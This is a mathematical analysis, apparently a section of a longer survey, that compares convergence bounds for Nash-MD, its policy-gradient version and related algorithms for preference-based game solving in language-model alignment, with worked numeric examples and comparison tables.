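A win rate cannot exceed 1, so KL(π*, μ) ≤ 1/(2τ) = 62.5. The theorem's bound falls below this value only after about 2,000 exact iterations. Until then, it is weaker than the bound that already holds for the reference policy without any training. In general, this takes about 16/τ iterations, or 800 to 3,200 for the values of τ that Munos and colleagues tried.

The training runs in "Nash Learning from Human Feedback" took 10,000 steps. The bound for 10,000 exact iterations would be 12.5, but the theorem does not cover these runs because they used approximate gradient steps with a fixed mixture weight.

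Some of this looseness is easy to remove. The following is an elementary check that does not appear in the proof by Munos and colleagues. Substituting the update into the KL divergence gives an exact identity:

KL(π, πₜ₊₁) = KL(π, m) − η P(π ≻ m) + log Σ m(y) exp(η P(y ≻ m))

Hoeffding's lemma bounds the last term. In the form given in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012), it concerns a random quantity U that always lies between a and b:

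log E[exp(η(U − E[U]))] ≤ η²(b − a)²/8

The win rate P(y ≻ m) of a response y drawn from m lies between 0 and 1 and has mean P(m ≻ m) = 1/2, so the last term of the identity is at most η/2 + η²/8. The rest of the proof is the same, with η²/8 replacing 2η². *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2018) applies the lemma in the same way to another exponential-weights algorithm.

The error at every step is now sixteen times smaller, and so is the final bound:

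KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 1 / (2τ²(T+1))

The constant-step radius likewise falls from 2η/τ to η/(8τ). For τ = 0.008, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Exact iterations T | Bound in Theorem 1 | Bound with Hoeffding's lemma |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 992 | 62 |
| 2,000 | 62 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 12.5 | 0.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.125 | 0.008 |

The sharper bound falls below the trivial bound of 62.5 after about 125 iterations, a more plausible length for a training run. It still decreases as 1/T and scales as 1/τ².

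Even the sharper bound can be far above the actual error. In the three-response cycle, the divergence after one, two and three steps was 0.0033, 0.0019 and 0.0013. Theorem 1 bounds these values at 16, 10.7 and 8, and the sharper version bounds them at 1, 0.67 and 0.5.

The bound is loose partly because Hoeffding's lemma has to cover the worst case, where half the responses always win and the other half always lose. For small steps, the true error is roughly η²/2 times the variance of the win rates under the mixture. At the second step of the example, that variance is about 0.016, which gives an estimated error of 0.014, compared with bounds of 0.22 from the lemma and 3.6 from the original inequality. The proof also discards the margin by which π* beats the mixture in the regularized game. Keeping that margin would reduce the bound further.

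### What being close to the equilibrium guarantees

Pinsker's inequality converts a KL divergence into a bound on win rates, which is easier to interpret. If KL(π*, π_T) = d, then no opponent's win rate against π_T can differ from its win rate against π* by more than √(d/2). A divergence of 0.02 therefore limits the difference to ten percentage points. With τ = 0.008, Theorem 1 guarantees this after about 6.25 million iterations, and the sharper bound after about 390,000. At a divergence of 12.5, the inequality gives no useful limit, because √(12.5/2) is greater than 1.

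The direction of the divergence also matters, because KL(π*, π_T) weights each response by its probability under the equilibrium. It becomes large when the trained policy almost never gives a response that the equilibrium gives often, but it is less sensitive to responses that only the trained policy gives. If π_T puts 1% of its probability on responses that π* never gives and is otherwise proportional to π*, the divergence is only about 0.01, however bad those responses are.

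The guarantee also concerns the regularized game. An opponent that ignores the penalty may beat π* more than half the time. The equilibrium condition limits its win rate to

P(π' ≻ π*) ≤ 1/2 + τ [KL(π', μ) − KL(π*, μ)]

With τ = 0.008, an opponent whose divergence from μ exceeds that of π* by 25 could win up to 70% of comparisons. Opponents no farther from μ than π* cannot win more than half. A smaller τ brings the equilibrium closer to that of the original game in this sense, but the convergence bound grows as 1/τ². Zhou and colleagues list no rate for Nash-MD's convergence to the original equilibrium.

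### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 describes an exact computation on a table of probabilities. At every iteration, the algorithm uses the true win rate of every response against the mixture, normalizes the mixture correctly, and updates all responses at once. There is no sampling error, and no neural network that might fail to represent the new policy. Zhou and colleagues note that the analysis does not show how noise affects Nash-MD, but short calculations with the same inequalities show which departures from these conditions matter most.

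Sampling the opponent is the most harmless one. Suppose the algorithm draws a single response y' from the exact mixture m and uses P(y ≻ y') as the score of every y. These scores still lie between 0 and 1, and their average over draws of y' is P(y ≻ m). Averaging the mirror-descent inequality therefore gives the same one-step bound for the expected divergence. The final rate is also unchanged, although any single run may do worse than the average.

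Scoring every response y is still impossible for text, so training has to use a few sampled responses and rely on the network to generalize to the others. The theorem does not cover this step.

Systematic errors are more damaging. If every estimated win rate may be wrong by up to ε in a consistent direction, the bound gains a term of up to 2ε/τ that more iterations cannot remove. With τ = 0.008, an error of one percentage point can add 2.5 to the divergence. A small τ keeps the penalty weak but makes the equilibrium more sensitive to the preference model. Even with exact computation, Nash-MD finds the equilibrium of the preference model it is given, which may differ from the equilibrium for the people whose judgements the model imitates.

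The same calculation applies when the opponent's responses come from a distribution other than the exact mixture. If the two distributions differ in total variation by δ, meaning that the probabilities they assign to any set of responses differ by at most δ, each win rate is wrong by at most δ and the extra term is at most 2δ/τ. With τ = 0.008 and δ = 0.1, that bound is 25. The actual term may be much smaller, since two quite different opponents can produce nearly the same win rates, but the theorem alone does not guarantee that.

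Errors in the update itself can build up. Suppose that after each iteration the log-probability of every response is wrong by up to ε. Under the theorem's schedule, these errors add at most ε(T+2)/3 to the bound after T iterations. This term grows with T because later steps are smaller and correct less of the divergence left by earlier steps. With ε = 0.01 and 10,000 iterations, it can reach 33, more than the 12.5 that Theorem 1 allows for the exact algorithm. For a response of 100 tokens, an error of 0.01 in the total log-probability averages only 0.0001 per token.

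## How other algorithms for the same game compare

The regularized game has only one equilibrium, so every algorithm that solves it ends at the same policy π*. The algorithms differ in the opponent they use and in their proven bounds on the number of iterations. Nash-MD plays against the geometric mixture, while most of the others play against the current policy, which is easier to sample from. Most of the theorems for these other algorithms, like Theorem 1, assume exact win rates and exact updates.

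### Self-play converges when there is a penalty

Without a KL penalty, the current policy in plain self-play can circle the equilibrium. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* cites this as the argument against mirror descent, and *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews examples where the behavior is even chaotic. A short calculation shows how the penalty changes the result.

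Take online mirror descent, which plays the regularized game against the current policy, and let its step size shrink towards zero. The policy then changes continuously with time s:

d/ds log π(y) = P(y ≻ π) − τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) + constant

Its divergence from the equilibrium changes at the rate

d/ds KL(π*, π) = −Σ (π*(y) − π(y)) [P(y ≻ π) − τ log(π(y)/μ(y))]

By the equilibrium condition, P(y ≻ π*) − τ log(π*(y)/μ(y)) is the same for every y. Subtracting it inside the square brackets changes nothing, because the differences π*(y) − π(y) sum to zero. The win rates then contribute

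P(π* ≻ π) − P(π* ≻ π*) − P(π ≻ π) + P(π ≻ π*) = 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0

and only the penalty terms remain:

d/ds KL(π*, π) = −τ [KL(π*, π) + KL(π, π*)]

With τ = 0 the divergence stays constant, so the policy follows the closed curves of the unregularized game. With any positive τ the policy spirals inwards, and the divergence falls at least as fast as exp(−τs).

Steps of finite size add a push away from the equilibrium that grows with the square of the step size, while the pull toward it grows only linearly. The proofs therefore assume step sizes that either shrink over time or stay small compared with τ.

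Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, shrink the steps. Their algorithm, INPO, is online mirror descent on the regularized game, with the same schedule ηₜ = 2/(τ(t+2)) as Nash-MD. They prove that

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 32C² / (τ²(T+1))

where C is the larger of 1 and Bτ, and B is an assumed limit on the size of log(πₜ(y)/μ(y)). The bound from the previous section for MTPO, the conversational algorithm in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, has the same form but limits the log ratios through the smallest reference probability, μ_min.

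For exact updates that start at μ, neither the assumption nor μ_min is necessary. Apart from normalization, each update moves log(πₜ(y)/μ(y)) part of the way towards P(y ≻ πₜ)/τ. That target lies between 0 and 1/τ, so the log ratio is never larger than 1/τ in size. So Bτ is at most 1, C equals 1, and the bound is 32/(τ²(T+1)), which is four times the bound in Theorem 1. With τ = 0.008 it equals 500,000/(T+1), compared with about 980 million/(T+1) in the earlier example with μ_min.

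Zhang and colleagues also bound the duality gap of the average policy. A policy's duality gap is the highest payoff an opponent can get against it minus the lowest payoff an opponent can hold it to. In a symmetric game, this is twice the amount by which the best opponent's payoff exceeds one half. For a suitable constant step size, the bound is proportional to √(D/T), where D is the largest possible KL divergence from μ. D equals log(1/μ_min), reached by always giving the rarest response, so this result does depend on rare responses.

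### A constant step gives a linear rate

Magnetic mirror descent keeps the step size constant. Sokota and colleagues introduced it in 2022, a year before Nash-MD. At each iteration it chooses the policy that maximizes

η P(π ≻ πₜ) − ητ KL(π, μ) − KL(π, πₜ)

The reference policy μ is the "magnet" that attracts every update. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* restates their theorem, which for this game gives

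KL(π*, π_T) ≤ KL(π*, π₀) / (1 + ητ)^T

as long as η ≤ τ/L². The number L measures how strongly a change in the opponent can affect the win rates. If the opponent's probabilities change by a total of d, no response's win rate changes by more than d/2, so L = 1/2 and the condition becomes η ≤ 4τ. A rate of this kind, where every iteration divides the error by a fixed factor, is called linear.

As the same paper points out, magnetic mirror descent with step size η produces the same policies as ordinary mirror descent on the regularized game with step size η/(1 + ητ), so it is not really a separate algorithm. INPO's exact update therefore also has linear last-iterate convergence when run with a small constant step size. Neither the convergence factor nor the limit on the step size involves μ_min.

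When τ is very small, the step size must be too. At τ = 0.008, the largest allowed η is 0.032, and each iteration divides the error by only 1.000256. Starting from the reference policy, whose divergence from π* is at most 62.5, this linear-rate bound reaches 0.02 after about 31,000 iterations. For Nash-MD, the same guarantee takes 6.25 million iterations under Theorem 1 and about 390,000 under the sharper bound that uses Hoeffding's lemma. After 10,000 iterations, however, the sharper Nash-MD bound is lower, at 0.78 compared with 4.8 for the linear-rate bound. The two cross near 20,000 iterations.

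Nash-MD's proven convergence rate is sublinear with the shrinking step sizes of Theorem 1, and linear with a constant step size until the bound reaches its floor. Other papers describe the rate differently. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* calls it sublinear, while *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls it linear.

### Trying an update before making it

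Extragradient methods can take much larger steps. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm, EGPO, first makes a trial update from πₜ against πₜ itself to get a policy π'. It then returns to πₜ and makes the real update against π', which serves as an estimate of the next policy.

The same algebra that limits the step size for self-play shows why the forecast helps. Write |p − q| for the total absolute difference between two policies. In self-play, the outward push in one iteration can be as large as

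(η/2) |π* − πₜ₊₁| · |πₜ − πₜ₊₁|

The first difference is the remaining distance to the equilibrium. Only the penalty, with its small weight τ, can cancel a push that depends on this distance, so η can be at most 4τ. With the trial update, the push is at most

(η/2) |π' − πₜ₊₁| · |π' − πₜ|

Both differences are now movements within a single iteration. The KL term that limits each update is strong enough to cancel this push for any η up to 2, however small τ is. The result for exact updates is

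KL(π*, π_T) ≤ KL(π*, π₀) / (1 + 2τ)^T

At τ = 0.008, this bound falls from 62.5 to 0.02 in about 510 iterations. Each iteration computes win rates twice, so this takes about 1,020 computations, compared with 31,000 for self-play with a constant step.

Chen and colleagues compare algorithms by the number of iterations they need to reach a duality gap of δ in the original game, without the penalty. Ignoring logarithms, they list 1/δ for EGPO and 1/δ² for Magnetic Preference Optimization. Setting τ proportional to δ gives the same exponents, since the number of iterations grows as 1/τ for the extragradient method and as 1/τ² for magnetic mirror descent. The same calculation gives a worse result for Nash-MD, on the order of 1/δ⁴ iterations under Theorem 1, because its KL bound must also fall to about δ².

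Cai and colleagues point out that when τ is chosen to suit the target, the accuracy or the number of iterations must be fixed in advance, and the guarantee covers only the final policy. If τ instead decreases during the run, the guarantee covers every iteration, but the best rate they cite for this approach is only about T^(−1/4).

### Solving a sequence of easier games

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* splits the problem into outer and inner iterations. Outer iteration k finds the equilibrium of a game with a second penalty, (τ/η) KL(π, πₖ), for moving away from the previous solution πₖ, where η is the step size of the outer loop. Together, the two penalties are equivalent to a single, stronger penalty with weight τ(1 + 1/η) whose reference policy is a geometric mixture of μ and πₖ. Nash-MD uses this mixture as the opponent rather than as the reference policy.

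The outer iterations satisfy

KL(π*, πₖ) ≤ KL(π*, π₀) / (1 + η/2)^k + 2ε/τ²

where ε measures how inaccurately the algorithm solves each inner game. With exact solutions ε is zero and the convergence is linear for any η. A larger η means fewer outer iterations but a weaker second penalty, which makes the inner games harder. One classical compromise, the mirror-prox method, chooses η proportional to τ, so that two best-reply steps are enough for each inner game. The number of iterations then grows as 1/τ, as it does for the extragradient method.

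Because of the error term, approximate solutions must be very accurate when τ is small. For a floor of 0.02 at τ = 0.008, ε can be at most 6.4 × 10⁻⁷. Since ε is a squared error, the regularized scores of all responses, which are identical at an exact equilibrium, must then be within 0.0008 of a common value.

The same paper studies self-play that takes gradient steps on a policy's parameters rather than directly on its probabilities. Even with exact gradients, its proof of last-iterate convergence requires τ above a threshold, which for a tabular softmax policy depends on the smallest reference probability. The paper leaves open whether the threshold reflects a real instability or only the method of proof. Adding the outer loop removes the threshold. For a single prompt and any τ up to 1, the combined method needs on the order of 1/ε gradient steps and 1/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic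 factors, to reduce the regularized payoff gap to ε. The batches must also grow during training, because the best reply keeps changing and sampling noise makes it harder to estimate.

### Rates that depend on the preferences

The bounds so far cover the worst possible preferences. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* gives a bound that improves when preferences are nearly transitive. In its algorithm, the opponent is the regularized best reply to the current policy πₜ. The policy then takes a step of limited size against this opponent, with penalties for moving away from μ and from πₜ.

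The rate depends on how well a sum f(y) + g(y') can reproduce the win probabilities P(y ≻ y'). Let Δ be the largest error over all pairs for the best choice of f and g. With the best step size that the theorem allows, the bound is

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ KL(π*, μ) / (1 + τ²/Δ²)^T

The error is at most 1/2, so in the worst case each iteration divides the divergence by 1 + 4τ², the same factor as for magnetic mirror descent. If the sum is accurate to five percentage points, Δ = 0.05 and the factor at τ = 0.008 is 1.0256. The bound then reaches 0.02 in about 320 iterations instead of 31,000.

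Choosing this step size requires knowing Δ, which is hard to compute for a large set of responses. Δ can be nonzero even when preferences are transitive. Under the Bradley-Terry model, win probabilities are a nonlinear function of the difference between two scores, so a sum reproduces them only approximately. The approximation is good when the scores are close together, because Δ then shrinks with the cube of the largest score difference. If Δ is smaller than τ, the algorithm converges without any limit on its steps, by taking one best reply after another.

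### Reaching the unregularized equilibrium

Some algorithms aim for the equilibrium of the original game, which has no penalty. One of them, Magnetic Preference Optimization, solves a regularized game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. Its paper proves that every round brings the solution closer to an unregularized equilibrium until it reaches one. Any algorithm with last-iterate convergence can solve the game in each round, and the paper gives Nash-MD as an example.

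The paper presents this as an advantage because the regularized equilibrium does not fully reflect human preferences. However, once μ is replaced, the penalty no longer keeps the policy near the supervised fine-tuned model, so the final policy can move far from it. The training algorithm also differs from the theorem, which assumes that the policy plays against its current self. The algorithm instead uses a frozen copy of an earlier policy as both opponent and reference, and renews that copy at fixed intervals.

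Optimistic multiplicative weights has no penalty at all. It predicts the next win rates from the latest change:

log πₜ₊₁(y) = log πₜ(y) + η [2P(y ≻ πₜ) − P(y ≻ πₜ₋₁)] + constant

Chen and colleagues prove that the current policy converges to an equilibrium of the unregularized game. If some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability, the KL divergence falls exponentially after an initial period. Earlier work required a unique equilibrium and had exponentially worse constants.

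The condition is plausible for a small cyclic game but not for text. A response that loses to every other response has probability zero in every equilibrium, so a single nonsensical response of this kind violates the condition. The constants are also a problem. If p is the smallest equilibrium probability, the exponential rate is proportional to p³, and the bound on the initial period can grow as 1/p⁶. With 1,000 responses, p is at most 0.001, so p³ is at most one in a billion. Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that the last policy of this algorithm can converge arbitrarily slowly, so no general rate can replace these constants.

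Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by having each player run an ordinary no-regret algorithm in the background and play the running average of that algorithm's policies, which makes the average the last policy played. Because win rates are linear in the opponent's policy, the players can still recover the feedback that the background algorithm needs. With optimistic updates in the background, the duality gap of the policy being played falls as (log d)/T, where d is the number of possible responses. For 100-token responses and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, log d is only about 1,080. For a language model, though, the average is just as hard to store as before.

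### The other Nash Mirror Descent

The algorithm of the same name in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* also aims at the unregularized equilibrium but trains no model. It samples N responses from μ and maintains two policies over them. In each iteration, the first policy takes a mirror-descent step from its own previous version, and the second takes a step from the result, using the same win rates. The algorithm answers with the average of the second policy over all iterations, which is easy to store because it is a list of N probabilities.

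Its theorem bounds the duality gap under people's true preferences instead of those of the learned preference model. If the model's root-mean-square error on pairs of responses from μ is ε, the gap is at most 5εC. Here C measures how well μ covers the possible responses and equals 1/μ_min, where μ_min is the probability μ gives the rarest response. Suppose there are three responses, the rarest has a probability of 10%, and ε = 0.01. The theorem then requires 212 samples and 113 iterations, and it guarantees a gap of at most 0.5, so no opponent wins more than 75% of the time. When the responses are whole texts, 1/μ_min is far too large for the bound to guarantee anything. The paper also proves that no algorithm can improve on the product εC by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

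### Simulations in small games

The simulations in these papers provide little evidence about Nash-MD. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* plots duality gaps for Kuhn poker, a two-player game with a three-card deck. It describes the results only qualitatively, reporting that standard deep reinforcement-learning methods have poor last-iterate convergence even in this small game. This illustrates the problem with unregularized self-play but does not test whether the geometric mixture is a better opponent.

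Chen and colleagues compare optimistic multiplicative weights with five other algorithms, not including Nash-MD, on random preference matrices. They use 10 responses when the policy is a table and 100 when it is a neural network, and they set τ = 0.001 for the regularized algorithms. In the table setting, the duality gap of the optimistic method falls exponentially on every matrix, while the regularized algorithms level off at a gap that depends on τ. The test setup partly determines this result, because the gap excludes the regularization penalty and most of the matrices have an equilibrium that uses every response. Three algorithms that solve an inner optimization problem at each iteration, including Magnetic Preference Optimization, fail to converge with ten inner steps and take 3 to 10 times as long to run as the algorithms without an inner problem.

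One simulation, in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, does include Nash-MD. A neural network receives a random matrix as its prompt and picks one of a fixed number of responses. The win probabilities depend on the matrix and do not fit a Bradley-Terry model. The paper compares Nash-MD, EGPO, the self-play methods Online IPO and Online DPO, and its own Nash Prox, which replaces the outer loop with a second penalty towards a moving average of past weights. Over 25 random seeds, Nash Prox achieves the lowest regularized payoff gap. Online DPO diverges, which is unsurprising because it assumes the Bradley-Terry model. The gap rises at times during training for every method except Nash Prox.

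The paper interprets these rises as evidence that last-iterate convergence requires a sufficiently large τ. The rises support this less strongly than the paper suggests, because a policy can move closer to π* in KL divergence while its payoff gap temporarily grows. Chen and colleagues also see noisy gaps in their own method, although it has a convergence proof, and recommend analysing the KL divergence for this reason. The neural network's approximation errors further complicate the interpretation because they affect the methods in different ways.

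The three-response cycle from the worked example allows a comparison without such errors. It has win probabilities of 0.9, τ = 0.5 and a reference policy of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Starting from μ, the divergence KL(π*, πₜ) develops as follows:

| Updates | Nash-MD | Online mirror descent, same schedule | Full best replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0275 | 0.0275 | 0.0275 |
| 1 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
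| 2 | 0.0019 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0001 | 0.00004 |

Full best replies, the crudest method, converge fastest here. The Markov-chain paper's theorem guarantees that they converge because Δ = 0.4 is below τ. The extragradient method is the slowest, although it has the best worst-case rate. With η = 2, its first iteration uses two win-rate computations and reaches only 0.0062.

A smaller τ reverses the ranking. In the same cycle with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, each full best reply near the equilibrium multiplies the policy's deviation by 2.3, so the policy spirals outwards. Self-play with the best constant step reduces the KL divergence by 16% per update, or 29% over two updates. The extragradient method reduces it by about 73% with the same two win-rate computations. This version is not a fair test of Nash-MD, because the reference policy μ is already the equilibrium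 and Nash-MD's first step lands there.

### What remains of Nash-MD's advantage

Like Nash-MD, self-play on the regularized game has last-iterate convergence. When its updates are exact and start from μ, self-play also has a bound without μ_min, so rare responses do not weaken the bound. Nash-MD's remaining advantages are a smaller constant, 8 instead of 32 under the same schedule, and a short proof that works from any initial policy and needs no assumption about log ratios. Its disadvantage is that it has to sample from the geometric mixture. Zhang and colleagues cite the difficulty of that sampling as a reason to use the current policy instead.

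In the table, D₀ is the initial divergence KL(π*, π₀), and the bounds apply to the last policy unless the table names the average.

| Algorithm | Opponent or extra step | Quantity bounded | Bound or rate | Dependence on τ and μ_min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Geometric mixture of πₜ and μ | KL from π* | 8/(τ²(T+1)) | 1/τ²; no μ_min |
| Online mirror descent, MTPO proof | Current policy | KL from π* | 32Q²/(τ²(T+1)) | 1/τ²; Q can grow with log(1/μ_min) |
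| Online mirror descent, INPO proof | Current policy | KL from π* | 32C²/(τ²(T+1)) | 1/τ²; C = 1 for exact updates from μ |
| Magnetic mirror descent | Current policy, constant step η ≤ 4τ | KL from π* | D₀/(1+ητ)^T | About 1/τ² iterations; no μ_min |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | Current policy; each solution becomes the new μ | Duality gap δ, original game | About 1/δ² iterations | Converges for fixed τ |
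| Extragradient (EGPO) | Trial update of the current policy, η ≤ 2 | KL from π* | D₀/(1+ητ)^T | About 1/τ iterations; no μ_min |
| Mirror descent from the Markov-chain paper | Best reply to the current policy | KL from π* | D₀/(1+τ²/Δ²)^T | About Δ²/τ² iterations for small τ; no μ_min |
| Proximal point | Equilibrium of a game with a second penalty | KL from π* | D₀/(1+η/2)^k + 2ε/τ² | Error floor grows as 1/τ²; μ_min affects the inner solver |
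| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Current policy, with a forecast from the last change | KL from an original equilibrium | Exponential after an initial period | No τ; depends on the smallest equilibrium probability |
| Running average of optimistic updates | Running average of the opponent's policies | Duality gap, original game | Proportional to log d/T | No τ or μ_min |
| Inference-time Nash Mirror Descent | Current policy on N sampled responses | Duality gap of the average, original game | 5ε/μ_min | No τ; grows as 1/μ_min |

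## The policy-gradient version and the effect of a fixed mixture weight

To train language models, Munos and colleagues replace the exact Nash-MD update with Nash-MD-PG, a policy-gradient version that uses sampled responses to estimate how the model's parameters θ should change. It still plays against the geometric mixture, but with a constant mixture weight β, so its stationary point is no longer the regularized equilibrium π*.

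### One training step

For each prompt, the current policy π generates a response y, and the mixture m, proportional to π^(1−β) μ^β, generates a response y'. The preference model then returns P(y ≻ y'), and the step changes θ in the direction

∇ log π(y) · [P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τ log(π(y)/μ(y))]

averaged over a batch of prompts. Moving along ∇ log π(y) makes y more likely. The square bracket is a weight: if it is negative, the step makes y less likely instead.

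In the three-response cycle with win probabilities of 0.9, suppose τ = 0.5, μ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the current policy is (0.682, 0.195, 0.123). If the policy generates c and the mixture generates a, the preference term is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The penalty subtracts 0.10 because c is more likely than under μ, which leaves a weight of 0.30. If the policy generates b and the mixture still generates a, the preference term is −0.4. The penalty adds 0.22 because b is less likely than under μ, so the weight is −0.18.

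Munos and colleagues note that no preference model is necessary if people can compare responses during training. A single judgement, recorded as 1 or 0, can replace P(y ≻ y'). This avoids the errors of a learned model but makes each step noisier.

The number 1/2 is a baseline that reduces noise. Subtracting a constant from the weight leaves the average gradient unchanged, because

Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

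Without the baseline, the preference term would never be negative, so it would push up the probability of any sampled response, even one that usually loses. Only the stronger pushes for better responses would eventually outweigh this. With the baseline, a response that wins 30% of the time gets a preference term of −0.2 on average. Many policy-gradient methods train a second network to predict a baseline, but here 1/2 is a natural choice because it is the win rate of any policy against itself.

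The penalty can be simplified in a similar way. The log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. When the model samples a token, the earlier tokens are already fixed, so their log ratios don't depend on the new token and only add noise. The gradient for each token can therefore omit them.

The mixture also depends on θ, since it contains π, but the gradient treats the mixture as fixed (a stop-gradient) because a player in the game controls only its own policy. Without the stop-gradient, the model would learn nothing in self-play (β = 0), because the regularized payoff of any policy against itself is exactly 1/2, so the gradient would always be zero. For β between 0 and 1, differentiating through the mixture would also reward the policy for making its opponent worse.

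### Why the penalty can refer to μ

The exact Nash-MD update penalizes divergence from the mixture, while Nash-MD-PG penalizes divergence from μ. For a single gradient step, the two penalties differ only by a factor of β.

Let πₜ be the policy at the start of the step and m its mixture with μ. The earlier formula for the divergence from a mixture gives, for any policy π,

KL(π, m) = (1 − β) KL(π, πₜ) + β KL(π, μ) + log Z

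where Z stays fixed during the step. Now take the gradient at π = πₜ. The first divergence has its minimum there, so its gradient is zero, and the last term is constant. What remains is

∇KL(π, m) = β ∇KL(π, μ)

At the same point, the gradient of the exact Nash-MD objective, η P(π ≻ m) − KL(π, m), is therefore

η ∇P(π ≻ m) − β ∇KL(π, μ)

If β = ητ, as in the theorem, this is η times the gradient of P(π ≻ m) − τ KL(π, μ), the gradient that Nash-MD-PG estimates. Munos and colleagues therefore argue that Nash-MD-PG captures the essence of Nash-MD.

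The identity holds only for the first gradient step. As soon as π differs from πₜ, the term KL(π, πₜ) pulls π back toward πₜ. This term has no effect in Nash-MD-PG, where only the learning rate limits the step.

### How the training algorithm departs from the theorem

Each iteration of exact Nash-MD solves a maximization problem completely, while Nash-MD-PG takes one gradient step towards the solution and then changes the opponent. Munos and colleagues describe a version more faithful to exact Nash-MD, which would hold πₜ and the mixture fixed for several gradient steps until the inner problem is solved. This would take more computation per iteration. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cautions that last-iterate convergence in this game requires careful, conservative updates, and in Nash-MD-PG how conservative the updates are depends on the learning rate.

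The policy gradient also steps in a different direction from the exact update. A tabular policy usually has one adjustable score, or logit, for each response, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. In the three-response cycle with π = μ, the responses win 58%, 30% and 62% of the time against the mixture. The exact update changes their log-probabilities in proportion to 0.08, −0.20 and 0.12, apart from a common constant. A policy gradient multiplies each number by the response's current probability, so the logits change in proportion to 0.048, −0.060 and 0.012. The logit of response a rises four times as much as that of c, although c has the higher win rate. The probability of a good but rare response therefore rises slowly. Munos and colleagues mention NeuRD, a policy-gradient method without this multiplication, as a possible alternative.

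The remaining differences concern β. In the theorem, β equals ητ and shrinks during training, while in Nash-MD-PG it is a separate hyperparameter that stays constant. Of these differences, keeping β constant has the largest effect on the final policy, because it changes the solution even when all other computations are exact.

### Where training settles when β is constant

Training can stop moving only where the average gradient is zero. For a tabular policy that gives every response some probability, this requires P(y ≻ m) − τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) to be the same for all y, so

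π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ m)/τ)

The stationary policy is thus the regularized best reply to the mixture. The equilibrium π* is the regularized best reply to itself, so the two policies generally differ when β > 0. A neural network may also converge to other points because it cannot change the probability of each response independently.

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, found a simple description of the mixture at this point. Substituting the stationary policy into the definition of the mixture gives

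m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−β) μ(y)^β

∝ μ(y)^(1−β) exp((1−β) P(y ≻ m)/τ) μ(y)^β

= μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ m) / (τ/(1−β)))

This is the equilibrium condition with τ/(1−β) in place of τ, so the mixture is the equilibrium of a game with a stronger penalty. The trained policy is the best reply to that mixture under the original penalty. Each regularized game has only one equilibrium, so the mixture is unique, and therefore so is the stationary policy.

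With τ = 0.008, a mixture weight of β = 0.125 corresponds to a regularization strength of about 0.0091 for the mixture, and β = 0.5 corresponds to 0.016, twice τ. At β = 1, the policy learns only to beat μ. Munos and colleagues point out that another policy may exploit a policy trained this way.

In the three-response cycle with τ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the mixture is the equilibrium for τ = 1. Solving the condition numerically gives win rates of 55.1%, 29.3% and 65.6% against it, and the following policies:

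| | a | b | c | KL(π*, policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy μ | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.0275 |
| Mixture at the stationary point | 0.636 | 0.246 | 0.118 | 0.0066 |
| Trained policy at the stationary point | 0.665 | 0.198 | 0.137 | 0.0007 |
| Equilibrium π* for τ = 0.5 | 0.647 | 0.207 | 0.146 | 0 |

The trained policy puts too much probability on response a because its opponent, the mixture, puts less probability than the equilibrium does on c, the response that beats a. Exact Nash-MD with a constant step η = 1 has the same stationary point, so this displacement from the equilibrium is part of the error allowed by the constant-step radius.

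The displacement hardly matters in this example, since the best opponent improves on an even regularized payoff by only 0.0004. It matters more when the penalty is weaker. In the cycle with win probabilities of 2/3, τ = 0.1 and a reference of 60%, 20% and 20%, setting β = 0.5 gives a trained policy of about 49%, 13% and 38%. The equilibrium is 47%, 17% and 35%, so the second response's probability is about a quarter lower than at equilibrium.

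The possible gain is bounded because π is the best reply to m. Let δ be the total variation distance between π and m. Playing against π instead of m changes any policy's win rate by at most δ, including π's own, so no opponent can beat the trained policy by more than 2δ in the regularized payoff. In the first example, δ is 0.048, so the bound is about 0.095, far above the actual gain. For language models, the bound may be useless because small differences in the probability of each token can make two distributions over whole responses almost disjoint.

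### The mixture as a player in its own right

A short calculation, which does not appear in either paper, shows what a constant β does to the path of training. It applies to updates that change log-probabilities directly, as exact mirror descent does. Apart from a constant, such an update changes log π(y) by

η [P(y ≻ m) − τ log(π(y)/μ(y))]

The mixture's log ratio log(m(y)/μ(y)) is 1−β times the policy's, again apart from a constant. The same update therefore changes log m(y) by

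(1−β)η [P(y ≻ m) − (τ/(1−β)) log(m(y)/μ(y))]

This is ordinary self-play by the mixture, with regularization strength τ/(1−β) and step size (1−β)η. The convergence results for self-play in a regularized game therefore apply to the mixture, and the trained policy converges with it.

The calculation also shows that a constant β multiplies the speed of the circling caused by cyclic preferences by 1−β but leaves the pull towards μ unchanged. For small τ, this relaxes the sufficient step-size condition from roughly η ≤ 4τ in self-play to roughly η ≤ 4τ/(1−β)². The largest permitted step is four times as large with β = 0.5, but only about 31% larger with β = 0.125.

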